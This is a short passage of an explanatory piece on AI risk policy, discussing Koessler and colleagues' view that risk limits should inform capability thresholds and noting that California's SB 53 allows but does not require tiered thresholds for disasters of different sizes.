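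Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. For now, the limits would mainly help set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safety measures. An example is the ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Testers can measure an ability far more reliably than anyone can estimate a frequency of one in a million.

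If the curve may be flat, developers need to set these thresholds separately for disasters of different sizes, because the abilities that could help kill 60 people may differ from those that could help kill a billion. SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds but does not require them, so a company could comply with a single tier that treats both disasters alike.
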